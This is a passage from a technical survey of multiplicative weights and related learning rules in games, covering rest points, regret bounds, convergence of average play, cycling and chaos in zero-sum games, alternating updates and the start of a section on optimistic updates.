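| Coordination game | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The sixteen points where learning can stop in rock-paper-scissors are the nine corners, where each player plays a single action, the Nash equilibrium, and six pairs of strategies in which each player mixes two actions. In one of these pairs, the row player mixes rock and paper in a 2:1 ratio, and the column player mixes rock and scissors in a 2:1 ratio. Rock and paper both earn the row player 1/3, so the row player keeps the same mix. The column player loses 1/3 with either rock or scissors and would win 2/3 by playing paper, but gives paper no weight.

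Two players who start at interior strategies never land exactly on a corner, so the question is whether they can approach one. Suppose they are near the corner where both show heads, and the row player shows tails with a small probability ε and the column player with a small probability δ. Tails earns the row player about 2 less than heads, so each round multiplies ε by about e^(−2η). Tails earns the column player about 2 more than heads, so each round multiplies δ by about e^(2η). At η = 0.1 the factors are 0.82 and 1.22. The row player's strategy therefore moves toward the corner while the column player's moves away. Even if δ starts at one in a million, it reaches 0.1 after about 58 rounds.

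At each of the other corners, too, one player has no reason to switch actions while the other would gain by switching. More generally, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) explains that, at a rest point of the replicator equation, the payoff of an unused action minus the player's average payoff is an eigenvalue. The rest point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when none of these eigenvalues is positive.

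### The folk theorem

Hofbauer and Sigmund collect the links between rest points and equilibria in what game theorists call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. For the replicator equation, it states that:

1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing, attracts all paths that start close enough to it.
3. If a path that starts in the interior converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.
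4. If paths that start close to a rest point always stay close, that point is a Nash equilibrium.

The third statement rules out the corners of matching pennies, and a direct argument shows that it also holds for MWU with any fixed step size. Suppose an interior path converges to a pair that is not an equilibrium. The limit must be a rest point, so one player has an action i that is unused at the limit but earns more than some action k in use, by a margin g. Payoffs change continuously, so once the path is close enough to the limit, the margin is at least g/2 in every round. From then on, each round multiplies the ratio x_i/x_k by at least e^(ηg/2), so the ratio grows without bound. But x_i must go to zero while x_k approaches a positive value, which is a contradiction.

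The proof depends on exact arithmetic. In standard double precision, a program that stores only q rounds it to 1 once the probability of tails falls below about 10^(−16), and the player then plays heads forever. Storing the logarithms of the weights avoids this problem.

None of the four statements holds in reverse. In particular, an interior path need not converge at all. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that when two separate groups of learners play each other, as in the games here, a rest point of the replicator equation attracts its whole neighbourhood only if it is a strict equilibrium. Strict equilibria are always pure, so a mixed equilibrium never attracts its whole neighbourhood. This is because the replicator equation, after a change of speed, preserves volume in the interior, and a flow that preserves volume can't shrink a neighbourhood to a point.

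In these games, linearity ensures that every rest point of gradient play is a Nash equilibrium. The folk theorem gives a roughly similar guarantee for MWU, by a longer argument. MWU has many rest points that are not Nash equilibria, but from an interior start it can converge only to equilibria.

### Logit dynamics, a different rule

As their example of research on multiplicative weights, Mazumdar and his co-authors cite Hommes and Ochea (2012), *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*. The rule in that paper is a different one. Under logit dynamics, players move gradually towards the softmax of their current payoffs:

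dx_i/dt = exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j) − x_i

The number β measures how sharply the players respond to payoff differences. MWU takes the softmax of payoffs summed over all past rounds, so an action with a small but lasting advantage eventually gets almost all the probability. Under logit dynamics, a lasting advantage of a given size leads only to a fixed imbalance between the actions' probabilities.

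Hommes and Ochea study logit dynamics in two three-strategy games and find stable cycles and several interior steady states. The multiple steady states conflict with the sentence that cites them. The replicator equation generically has at most one interior rest point, because such points solve a system of linear equations. It also cannot produce these cycles, since Hofbauer and Sigmund note that it has no isolated periodic orbits in evolutionary games with three strategies. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras found that MWU does cycle in zero-sum games, but Hommes and Ochea's results are not evidence of this.

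Rest points of logit dynamics are generally not exact Nash equilibria at all. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for any two actions i and k,

ln(x_i / x_k) = β(u_i − u_k)

The logit rule gives every action positive probability, so a pure equilibrium can never be a rest point. If a player uses every action at an exact equilibrium, the actions have equal payoffs, and the rule then gives them equal probabilities. So a logit rest point is an exact equilibrium only when both players mix all their actions evenly, as in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma with β = 1, each player cooperates with probability 0.227 and gives up about 0.28 a round compared with always defecting. With β = 5, the probability of cooperating falls to 0.0065.

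Sandholm describes the gap between logit rest points and Nash equilibria using virtual payoffs, which add to each action's real payoff a bonus that grows as the action becomes rarer. At a logit rest point, the virtual payoffs are equal across actions, but the real ones generally are not. The bonus shrinks as β grows.

The number of rest points can also differ from the number of equilibria. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024) work out every case for a single population that plays a two-strategy game against itself in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*. The prisoner's dilemma has one rest point at every β. A coordination game has one when β is small and three when it is large, and the three approach the game's three equilibria as β goes to infinity. For the coordination game used here, the number changes at β = 1. At β = 2, the probability of heads is about 0.02, 0.5 and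 0.98 at the three rest points.

MWU produces the same rest points if it is changed so that the player forgets a little each round, multiplying the old log-probabilities by 1 − λ before adding ηu. A rest point must then satisfy the logit formula with β = η/λ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, β is 10, and the false rest points at the corners of matching pennies disappear. In the prisoner's dilemma, the probability of cooperating settles at about 0.00005 instead of falling to zero.

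## Does the average of past play reach equilibrium, and how fast?

In a zero-sum game, the average of past play approaches equilibrium. If both players run multiplicative weights for T rounds with a suitable step size, the duality gap of their average play is at most √(2 ln n / T), where n is the number of actions each player has and the payoffs span a range of 1. This holds even if the strategies themselves never converge. The proof bounds each player's regret and adds the two bounds.

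### One player's regret

Rakhlin and Kleiner (2008), in *Online Learning*, prove the regret bound by tracking the sum of the weights before normalisation. They work with losses, but the argument is the same for payoffs between 0 and 1. Each of the n actions starts with weight 1, so the initial sum W_1 is n. Round t then multiplies the weight of action i by exp(ηu_{t,i}).

1. The final sum is at least as large as any one of its weights, including the weight of the action with the highest total payoff. That weight is exp(η max_i U_i), so

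 ln(W_{T+1} / W_1) ≥ η max_i U_i − ln n

2. In round t, the sum grows by the factor Σ_i x_{t,i} exp(ηu_{t,i}), which is an average of exponentials. Such an average is larger than the exponential of the average payoff, but an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding limits the excess:

 ln(W_{t+1} / W_t) ≤ η x_t·u_t + η²/8

3. Adding this up over T rounds gives an upper limit on the same quantity that step 1 bounds from below. Putting the two together and dividing by η gives

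 Reg(T) ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8

Hoeffding's inequality is nearly tight here. If two equally likely actions pay 0 and 1 and η = 0.1, the sum of the weights grows by a factor of 1.052585, and the inequality gives an upper bound of 1.052586.

The term (ln n)/η is the cost of starting with no idea which action is best, and a larger step reduces it. The term ηT/8 is the cost of reacting to every round, and a larger step increases it. The two are equal at η = √(8 ln n / T), which minimises their sum and gives

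Reg(T) ≤ √(T ln n / 2)

For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the step size is 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. The proof assumes nothing about the opponent, so the bound holds for any sequence of payoff vectors, including one an adversary picks.

In the running example, the row player starts at p = 0.6 rather than at an even mix, so ln n becomes ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 if tails is the better action. Payoffs in matching pennies run from −1 to 1, a range of 2, which multiplies the second term by four and makes it ηT/2.

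### From regret to equilibrium

Let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies over T rounds. In a zero-sum game, the row player's regret per round is

max_i (Aȳ)_i − (1/T) Σ_t x_t'Ay_t

and the column player's is

(1/T) Σ_t x_t'Ay_t − min_j (A'x̄)_j

The average payoff that the players earned appears in their per-round regrets with opposite signs, so it cancels when the two regrets are added. The sum is max_i (Aȳ)_i − min_j (A'x̄)_j, which is the duality gap of average play (x̄, ȳ). This equality holds for any pair of learning rules. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) uses it to turn regret bounds into convergence rates.

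With 10 actions each and 10,000 rounds of MWU, the gap is therefore at most about 0.021. With 1,000 actions each it is at most about 0.037, and with a million about 0.053. The bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions, but halving it takes four times as many rounds. Getting it down to 0.001 with 10 actions each takes about 4.6 million rounds.

The same calculation proves von Neumann's minimax theorem. The player who commits second can't do worse than the player who commits first, so

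max_x min_y x'Ay ≤ min_y max_x x'Ay

The quantity max_i (Aȳ)_i is at least the right-hand side, because ȳ is only one of the column player's options. Likewise, min_j (A'x̄)_j is at most the left-hand side. The difference between the two sides is therefore no larger than the gap of average play. That gap is at most √(2 ln n / T) for every T, so the difference must be zero.

Freund and Schapire proved the theorem this way in 1996, except that only one player in their proof learns. The opponent sees the learner's mixed strategy each round and picks the best reply to it. Such an opponent never has positive regret, so the learner's regret alone bounds the gap. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this halves the bound to about 0.011. A best reply can always be a single column, so after T rounds the opponent's average strategy uses at most T columns, however many the game has.

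In their journal version, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), Freund and Schapire base their analysis on the KL divergence and stress that the bounds hold against any opponent. In a zero-sum game, a player who uses MWU therefore earns, on average, at least the value of the game minus the regret per round.

### Fixed steps

The step √(8 ln n / T) depends on the number of rounds T, so the player has to know T in advance. If the player fixes η instead, regret per round is at most (ln n)/(ηT) + η/8, and this bound approaches η/8 as T grows. The table gives the resulting bounds on the gap of average play for two players with 10 actions each.

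| Rounds | Bound with η = 0.1 | Bound with η tuned to the number of rounds | Tuned η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.0021 | 0.0043 |

The leftover error comes from moving in discrete steps. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that, for a family of continuous-time rules that includes the replicator equation, regret per unit of time is at most a constant divided by the time elapsed. For the replicator equation started from an even mix, the constant is ln n. Since T rounds of MWU correspond to ηT units of time, the continuous-time bound is (ln n)/(ηT), without the leftover error.

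A player who doesn't know T can shrink the step over time, playing the softmax of total past payoffs with η = √(8 ln n / t) in round t. *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, proves that regret is then at most 2√(T ln n / 2) + √(ln n / 8), about twice the bound for a known horizon. In the example with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most 0.043 instead of 0.021.

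The leftover error comes from the bound, and actual play may do better. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, points out that with a constant step the standard analysis doesn't settle whether the averages converge. Cheung also shows that very small steps have a drawback. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, unless play starts at an equilibrium, some player's regret per round is at least a constant divided by ηT for all large enough T.

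In matching pennies, one can calculate the gap of the averages exactly. Each round adds 2η(2q − 1) to the row player's log-odds of heads and subtracts 2η(2p − 1) from the column player's. Summing over T rounds gives

Gap(x̄, ȳ) = (|change in row log-odds| + |change in column log-odds|) / (2ηT)

In the running example with η = 0.1, the strategies go once around the equilibrium in about 64 rounds and return to roughly p = 0.63, q = 0.50. The row player's log-odds have moved from 0.41 to about 0.55, and the column player's are back near zero. Because these net changes are small, the averages have a gap of about 0.01. The general bound is much looser here, at 0.35 after this many rounds and never below 0.1 at this step size.

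### Why no step size beats the square root

An adversary can force MWU to incur regret of order √T over T rounds. An opponent who also runs MWU is more predictable, but *Hedging in games* (Chen and Peng, 2020) shows that this doesn't improve the √T rate. For every large enough T and every step size, there is a game with two actions per player in which at least one player's regret is of order √T at some point between rounds T and T + √T. Both players start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 on their two actions. The proof uses three games because regret is large for different reasons at different step sizes.

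If η is of order 1/√T or smaller, learning is too slow. The example is a game in which the column player's payoff is constant, so the column player never changes strategy. One of the row player's actions always earns 0.4 more than the other, but the row player starts with probability only 0.4 on it and takes about 1/η rounds to reach an even mix. In each of those rounds the row player earns at least 0.2 less than the better action would, so the regret is at least about 0.2/η, which is at least of order √T.

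If η is 3 or more, the players overshoot. In this game, both players lose 1 when their actions match and win 1 when they differ. They start at the same point and see the same payoffs, so their strategies are always identical. At η = 3, each player's probability of choosing the first action goes from 0.40 to 0.69, then 0.19, then 0.91. The players lose on average in every round, while the total payoff of the better fixed action is never below zero, so regret grows in proportion to T.

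Matching pennies covers the step sizes in between. Chen and Peng prove that the KL divergence from equilibrium after T rounds is at least c√T·η for some constant c. At least one player, say the row player, is therefore close to playing a pure strategy and takes on the order of √T rounds to come back. For much of that time one player loses to the other, and the loser's total payoff falls by an amount of order √T. Some fixed action in matching pennies always at least breaks even in hindsight, so the loser has regret of order √T over those rounds.

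Chen and Peng state their theorem for regret, but in matching pennies their lemma also limits how fast the averages converge. Each player's KL divergence is at most half the absolute value of their log-odds, so the absolute values of the two players' log-odds must sum to at least 2c√T·η. The exact formula above then gives a gap of at least about c/√T. So for these step sizes, average play in matching pennies approaches equilibrium no faster than the general bound guarantees, up to a constant factor. The constant in the proof is tiny (one step uses 10^(−10)), so the result settles the growth rate but gives no useful estimate for a realistic number of rounds.

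The limit applies to plain MWU. Rules that predict the next payoff vector can keep the sum of the two players' regrets bounded in zero-sum games, which makes the gap of the average strategies shrink like 1/T.

### Outside zero-sum games

The regret bound still holds in a general-sum game, since it assumes nothing about the opponent. The step from regret to equilibrium fails, because the players' earnings no longer cancel. The total gap of the average strategies is then

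(sum of regrets per round) + (1/T) Σ_t x_t'(A + B)y_t − x̄'(A + B)ȳ

The last two terms are the players' average combined payoff per round minus the combined payoff they would get by independently playing their average strategies. They cancel when A + B = 0. Otherwise the difference can be large, for example when the players' strategies move together over time.

Low regret does guarantee that the average of the joint play, meaning the products x_{t,i} y_{t,j} averaged over rounds t, is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over pairs of actions, neither player would gain on average by committing to one fixed action in advance. Farina notes that the approximation error is the larger of the two players' regrets per round, whereas in zero-sum games the error in the Nash equilibrium is their sum.

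This guarantee is weak because a coarse correlated equilibrium can put all its probability on strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) show this in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* with a coordination game that has two good actions, A and B, and a slightly worse copy of each. Suppose each player earns 1 if both choose the same letter and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 for using a copy. If both players use their copies of A half the time and their copies of B the other half, always matching, each earns 0.9. A player who always played A or always played B instead would match only half the time and earn 0.5 on average, so neither player has any regret. Yet each player would earn 0.1 more in every round by replacing each copy with the original.

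The average strategies in this example are not a Nash equilibrium either. If each player independently chose between the two copies at random, each would earn 0.4 but could earn 0.5 by switching to A, so the total gap is 0.2.

MWU would not stay at this point. Each round multiplies the ratio of a copy's probability to the original's by e^(−0.1η), so at η = 0.1 the ratio halves about every 69 rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a broad class of regret-based rules, including regret matching, also eliminates strictly dominated actions. The example shows that low regret implies little by itself, so any stronger conclusion has to come from the particular rule or game.

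### What averaging costs

A running average requires a second list of probabilities as long as the strategy, which the program updates each round by

x̄ ← x̄ + (x_t − x̄)/t

Storing a running average of the strategies takes little memory for a game with 1,000 actions, but in a very large game it can double the memory needed for strategies. A player can also draw one past round at random and use the strategy from that round, which gives each action the same probability as the average would. This requires storing every past strategy, which is 10 million numbers for 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds.

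Early mistakes also fade slowly from the plain average. If a player plays only a useless action for the first 100 rounds and never plays it again, the average after 10,000 rounds still gives that action a probability of 1%.

A bigger limitation is that the players don't play their average strategies. In a zero-sum game, each player's average payoff per round does differ from the game's value by at most the regret bound. But in the running example, the row player's average p after 64 rounds is almost exactly 0.5, which leaves an opponent almost nothing to exploit, while the current p is about 0.63. A column player who knew the current p could expect to win about 0.27 in the next round by showing tails.

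## What do the players' strategies do from round to round?

In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, if both players use multiplicative weights, their strategies move away from the equilibrium, however small the steps. In matching pennies, the strategies spiral outwards until each player is almost certain to pick the same action for long stretches, though the average of past play still approaches the equilibrium. The replicator equation, which multiplicative weights follows in the limit of very small steps, circles the equilibrium at a fixed KL divergence. The outward drift therefore comes entirely from the discrete steps, and it largely disappears if the players take turns.

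### The conserved quantity

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of x_i changes at the rate at which action i beats the player's average payoff. The KL divergence from the equilibrium (x*, y*) depends on the current strategies only through these logarithms, weighted by the equilibrium probabilities. In a zero-sum game, the row player's part therefore changes at the rate x'Ay − x*'Ay, and the column player's part at the rate x'Ay* − x'Ay. Adding them gives

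dKL/dt = x'Ay* − x*'Ay

If the equilibrium is interior, every action of the row player earns the value v against y*, so x'Ay* = v for every x. Likewise, x*'Ay = v for every y. These two terms cancel, so the KL divergence never changes.

In matching pennies, the KL divergence is −½ ln(16p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), so the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. In the running example, which starts at (0.6, 0.5), the product is 0.06. The path goes through (0.5, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) before returning to the start. These three points and the start are the four picked by hand for the table in the opening section. One circuit takes a little over 2π units of time.

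Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove the same result for follow the regularised leader in continuous time. Each player can have a different regulariser, and the conserved quantity is a sum with one term per player. Bailey and Piliouras, in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, compare such games to closed physical systems like the Earth and the Moon, which never settle.

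### Why the players keep coming back

With two actions each, a constant KL divergence forces the players around a closed curve. In rock-paper-scissors, the two players have four free probabilities between them, so a constant KL divergence only confines their strategies to a three-dimensional surface. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also use an argument about volume to show that the strategies return.

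Take as coordinates the differences between the summed payoffs of a player's actions, which in matching pennies are the log-odds a = ln(p/(1 − p)) and b = ln(q/(1 − q)). They change at the rates

da/dt = 2(2q − 1)
db/dt = −2(2p − 1)

The rate at which a changes depends only on b, and the rate at which b changes depends only on a. By Liouville's theorem, a set of starting points may therefore stretch and bend as it moves, but its volume stays the same. This holds in any of these games, because a player's payoffs depend only on what the opponent does.

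Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that if a volume-preserving flow stays within a bounded region, some points in any small blob of starting points later return to that blob. The blob keeps the same volume as it moves, and a bounded region has no room for infinitely many copies of it without overlap, so its positions at two different whole-number times must overlap. Running time backwards from the overlap shows that some points return to the original blob. A refinement of this argument shows that almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to itself, infinitely often. The region is bounded here because the constant KL divergence keeps every probability away from zero. The theorem gives no estimate of how long a return takes.

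*Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that play remains recurrent when the payoffs vary periodically but the interior equilibrium stays the same, although the average strategies can fail to converge to that equilibrium. For example, suppose the stakes in matching pennies rise and fall in time with the players' cycle. The players follow the same curve as they would with fixed stakes, but they move slowly whenever the stakes are low, so their average strategies shift towards that part of the curve. Their average payoffs still converge to the average of the games' values.

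### Games without an interior equilibrium

The formula for dKL/dt also covers zero-sum games in which the equilibrium leaves some actions unused. In any equilibrium, x'Ay* is at most v and x*'Ay is at least v, so the KL divergence never rises. Suppose the row player in matching pennies has a third action, forfeiting, which pays −0.5 whatever the column player does. The KL divergence then falls at the rate 0.5f, where f is the probability of forfeiting. Since the divergence cannot go below zero, f tends to zero.

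Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, in general, the probability of any action that isn't part of an equilibrium goes to zero. The players then wander among the remaining actions as they would in a game with an interior equilibrium. They converge to an equilibrium only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and it is pure.

### What a step adds

Now let the players take real MWU steps. One step adds ηu_i − ln Z to the logarithm of x_i, where Z = Σ_k x_k exp(ηu_k) is the sum that normalises the probabilities. Summing over both players, the terms that cancelled in continuous time cancel again. What remains, for each player, is

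ln(Σ_k x_k exp(ηu_k)) − η Σ_k x_k u_k

This is the logarithm of an average exponential minus the average exponent, which is positive unless all the player's actions earn the same. The regret proof used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the same quantity from above. Cheung bounds it from below. If V is the variance of exp(ηu_k) when the player draws k from the current strategy, then for payoffs between −1 and 1 and η ≤ 1/4,

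V/4 ≤ increase in KL from that player ≤ V

If the players have different step sizes, each player's term must first be divided by that player's η. For small steps, V is about η² times the variance of the payoffs, and the true increase is about half of V.

In the first round of the running example with η = 0.1, only the column player contributes to V, with payoffs of −0.2 and +0.2. V is therefore 0.0004, and the bounds on the increase in KL divergence are 0.0001 and 0.0004. The divergence actually increases by 0.0002, from 0.02041 to 0.02061, and reaches 0.02081 after the second round. By the end of the first circuit, after about 64 rounds, it has nearly doubled.

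In the space of summed payoffs, the replicator equation moves along the level curves of the KL divergence, which are convex. An MWU step follows the tangent instead, and the tangent lies outside the curve, so the drift is outward. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras, 2022) gives this explanation for mirror descent in general.

Close to the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round multiplies the KL divergence by about 1 + η².

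| Step size η | Rounds per circuit | Growth of KL per circuit | Rounds for KL to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | ×1.87 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 628 | ×1.065 | 6,900 |
| 0.001 | 6,283 | ×1.006 | 690,000 |

Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. In matching pennies, the step size that minimises the regret bound for T rounds is √(2 ln 2 / T). With that step size, a small KL divergence still grows about fourfold over the T rounds, however large T is.

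Cheung proves by contradiction that the players' strategies approach the boundary. If the KL divergence stayed below some limit forever, the strategies would remain in a region away from the boundary and, because the divergence never falls, away from every equilibrium. In such a region the payoff variance has a positive minimum, so the divergence would rise by at least a fixed amount every round and eventually pass the limit. The divergence therefore grows without bound, so in every late enough round some probability is close to zero.

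Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, reached this result independently. According to Cheung, their version covers the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family and allows step sizes that shrink slowly. The formula for matching pennies suggests why slowly shrinking steps do not stop the drift. If the step in round t is c/√t, the squares of the first T steps add up to about c² ln T, which grows without limit. With steps of c/t, the sum is finite and the drift can stop. The result is weaker for rules that can set a probability to exactly zero, such as gradient play. Under these rules, the players come arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often but may move away from it in between.

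### Near extinction and recovery

The players' strategies can't settle at a point on the boundary, because MWU from an interior start can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and the equilibrium here is interior. Cheung shows that when the interior equilibrium is unique and the steps are small enough, at least two probabilities fall below any given threshold infinitely often and recover infinitely often.

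The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one of the row player's actions stayed rare forever. The game would then be almost the same as the game without that action, so the regret bound would bring the row player's average payoff close to the smaller game's value. But the regret bound for the full game puts the average close to the full game's value, and the two values differ. The allowed step size depends on θ, which Cheung defines as the smallest change in value from deleting any one action. In matching pennies, a row player without heads loses every round, so θ = 1. The theorem then covers any step below 1/7, including η = 0.1, and the probabilities recover to at least 1/7 each time.

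Cheung leaves open which probabilities behave this way in general, but in matching pennies all four do. The row player's p can fall through 1/2 only while q is below 1/2. As it does, p adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, so q must account for nearly all of it and be close to zero. When p rises through 1/2, q must be close to one. The same reasoning applies with the players swapped.

By a rough calculation, the KL divergence gains about η each time p or q passes through 1/2, and the time between these crossings grows in proportion to the divergence. The divergence therefore grows roughly like η√(2T), in line with the lower bound of order η√T that Chen and Peng proved. With η = 0.1, it reaches 10 after about 6,500 rounds. A circuit then takes about 450 rounds, and in the middle of each quarter of the circuit both players put more than 99.99% probability on one action. The duality gap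 of their average strategies is still below 0.02 at this point, by the exact formula for average play in matching pennies.

### Chaos

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, applied the volume argument to real MWU steps. For matching pennies, the calculation fits on one line. In the coordinates a and b, one round multiplies the area of a tiny blob of starting points by

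1 + 16η² p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

At p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and η = 0.1, this factor is 1.0096. In a general zero-sum game, it is about 1 + Cη², where C is the variance of A_ij − (Ay)_i − (A'x)_j when the players draw i and j from their current strategies. In a nontrivial game, C has a positive minimum on any region away from the boundary, so volume grows exponentially as long as the players stay in such a region.

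If the volume of a set of starting points in d dimensions grows by a factor of 1 + β per round, its diameter grows by a factor of at least about 1 + β/d per round, so some neighbouring starting points separate exponentially fast. This is called Lyapunov chaos, after a standard measure of how quickly small differences grow, and it has been used to explain why rounding errors spoil long simulations of MWU. Any expanding system is chaotic in this sense, even the rule that doubles a number every round. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the expansion is just the outward spiral, and at η = 0.1 two nearby paths take about 139 rounds to double their distance.

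Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, also prove a property they call unavoidability. If C has a positive minimum on a region, then arbitrarily close to every point in the region there is a starting point from which play eventually leaves it. Otherwise, some small ball of starting points would stay inside forever, and its volume would grow exponentially. But each summed payoff, after scaling, changes by at most η per round, so after t rounds the ball fits into a box whose sides have grown by at most 2ηt. The volume of that box grows only like a power of t, which contradicts exponential growth when t is large. The proof requires η below 1/(32n²m²), where n and m are the numbers of actions. For matching pennies, this bound is about 0.002.

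The second conclusion, extremism, is that for almost every payoff matrix, a dense set of starting points leads to a round in which both players put at least 1 − δ on a single action. Under one further condition on the payoffs, play also leaves and revisits such points infinitely often. The theorem applies even to starting points right next to an interior equilibrium, but it requires tiny step sizes. For matching pennies with δ = 0.01, η must be below about 1.5 × 10^(−13), and at that step size one circuit takes about 4 × 10^13 rounds. The restriction probably comes from the method of proof, because in matching pennies the spiral described above reaches the same corners at η = 0.1.

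### When players see sampled actions

So far each player has responded to the opponent's whole mixed strategy. In practice, a player often sees only the action the opponent drew. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies this case, where players still learn what each of their own actions would have earned, but only against the drawn action.

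The equilibrium is then no longer a rest point. If both players start at p = q = 1/2 in matching pennies with η = 0.1 and the column player happens to show heads, the row player's payoffs are +1 and −1, and p moves to 0.55. The sampled payoffs equal the true ones on average, so the cancelling terms still cancel in expectation. But the sampled payoffs vary far more between actions, which makes each player's variance term much larger. The KL divergence rises by about 0.01 in this first round, fifty times as much as in the first round of the running example.

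Bailey and colleagues prove that if the game has an interior equilibrium with rational probabilities, the share of rounds that players spend in any fixed region away from the boundary goes to zero. Once play has left such a region, the expected time until it returns is infinite. For two players using small steps, in a game whose payoffs differ within every row and every column, they also prove that, in the long run, the players spend almost all their time near pure strategies. This is stronger than Cheung's result, which guarantees only that one probability is small at any time.

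Their simulation of matching pennies starts at the equilibrium and runs for 3,000 rounds with η = 0.1. The strategies soon gather at the corners and mostly move from one to the next in the same direction. These moves are short, with p typically taking six rounds to go from 0.375 to 0.625. They also ran 90 random games with 10, 20 or 40 actions per player for 20,000 rounds each. Regret grew like a power of the number of rounds, with exponents between 0.33 and 0.73. The general bound for a fixed step allows regret to grow linearly, so it seems pessimistic for these games. One reason may be that a player who stays near the same corner for many rounds adds little regret.

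### Taking turns

The drift depends on both players moving at once. Suppose instead that the row player moves first and the column player responds to the new strategy:

a_{t+1} = a_t + 2η(2q_t − 1)
b_{t+1} = b_t − 2η(2p_{t+1} − 1)

Each half of this update shifts one coordinate by an amount that depends only on the other coordinate. Such a shift shears a region without changing its area, so a full round preserves area exactly, as the replicator equation does.

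For gradient play without limits on the strategies, one can also find the exact curve. Let the row player choose any number x to maximise xy, and the column player any number y to minimise it. If both move at once, each round multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². If they alternate, with the row player first, the quantity

x² + y² + ηxy

never changes. For η below 2 its level curves are ellipses, so the players circle forever without spiralling outwards. James Bailey, Gauthier Gidel and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2020 that alternating gradient play has such bounded orbits in unconstrained zero-sum games, and that its regret stays bounded.

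Wibisono and colleagues extend the idea to mirror descent, which includes MWU. When the equilibrium is interior, the corrected quantity for MWU is the KL divergence plus η/2 times the first mover's payoff. In the running example, the KL divergence rises to 0.02061 and then 0.02081, almost as before. The corrected quantity is 0.02041 at the start and after each of the two rounds. Over a circuit, the KL divergence stays between about 0.019 and 0.021 instead of nearly doubling. The strategies still do not converge, but keep circling at roughly their original distance.

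For MWU the corrected quantity isn't exactly constant, because the KL divergence is not a quadratic function of the summed payoffs. It can change by order η³ each round, and these changes might add up over a long run. Wibisono and colleagues conjecture that orbits stay bounded under suitable regularisers when the payoff matrix is the identity, but their evidence is only numerical.

They do prove that, with a step of order T^(−1/3), the duality gap of the average strategies is of order T^(−2/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for simultaneous play. Jonas Katona, Xiuyuan Wang and Wibisono improved this to T^(−4/5) in 2026 by adding more correction terms. In *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, Nan and Kroer (2026) let the number of correction terms grow with ln T and obtain a gap of order (ln T)/T with a constant step of order 1/ln T. Their theorem covers plain alternating MWU in every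 finite zero-sum game, including games without an interior equilibrium. They developed the proof with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and checked it in the proof language Lean.

The 1/T rate matters more than the constants here. For matching pennies, the bound on the gap is about 4 × 10^7 / T, which is smaller than the ordinary bound for simultaneous play only after roughly 3 × 10^14 rounds. The actual gap can be far smaller, since the exact formula for matching pennies limits the gap of the averages to about 5/T as long as the running example stays near its curve.

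Yixin Tao and Weiqiang Zheng, in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (2026), and Mengxiao Zhang, in *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026), remove the logarithm of T by modifying exponential weights, so that alternating players with d actions each reach a gap of order (ln d)/T. But Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that fictitious play, which has no penalty for moving, can have regret of order √T in matching pennies even when the players take turns.

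## Does predicting the opponent's next move make the strategies converge?

In zero-sum games, the players' strategies converge to an equilibrium if both players respond to a forecast of the next payoff vector instead of the latest one. Under plain MWU, only their average strategies converge. The modified rule, optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), stores just one extra payoff vector. Proving that it converges was hard because some of MWU's rest points aren't equilibria, and a proof has to rule out that play ends up at one of them.

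### The forecast

OMWU replaces the payoff vector u_t in the MWU rule with 2u_t − u_{t−1}:

x_{t+1,i} = x_{t,i} exp(η(2u_{t,i} − u_{t−1,i})) / Σ_j x_{t,j} exp(η(2u_{t,j} − u_{t−1,j}))

The new vector extends the latest change in payoffs by one round, so if the payoff of heads rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the rule uses 0.5. When these vectors are summed over all rounds, with u_0 = 0, the exponent is η times the total past payoff, with the latest round counted twice as a prediction of the next.

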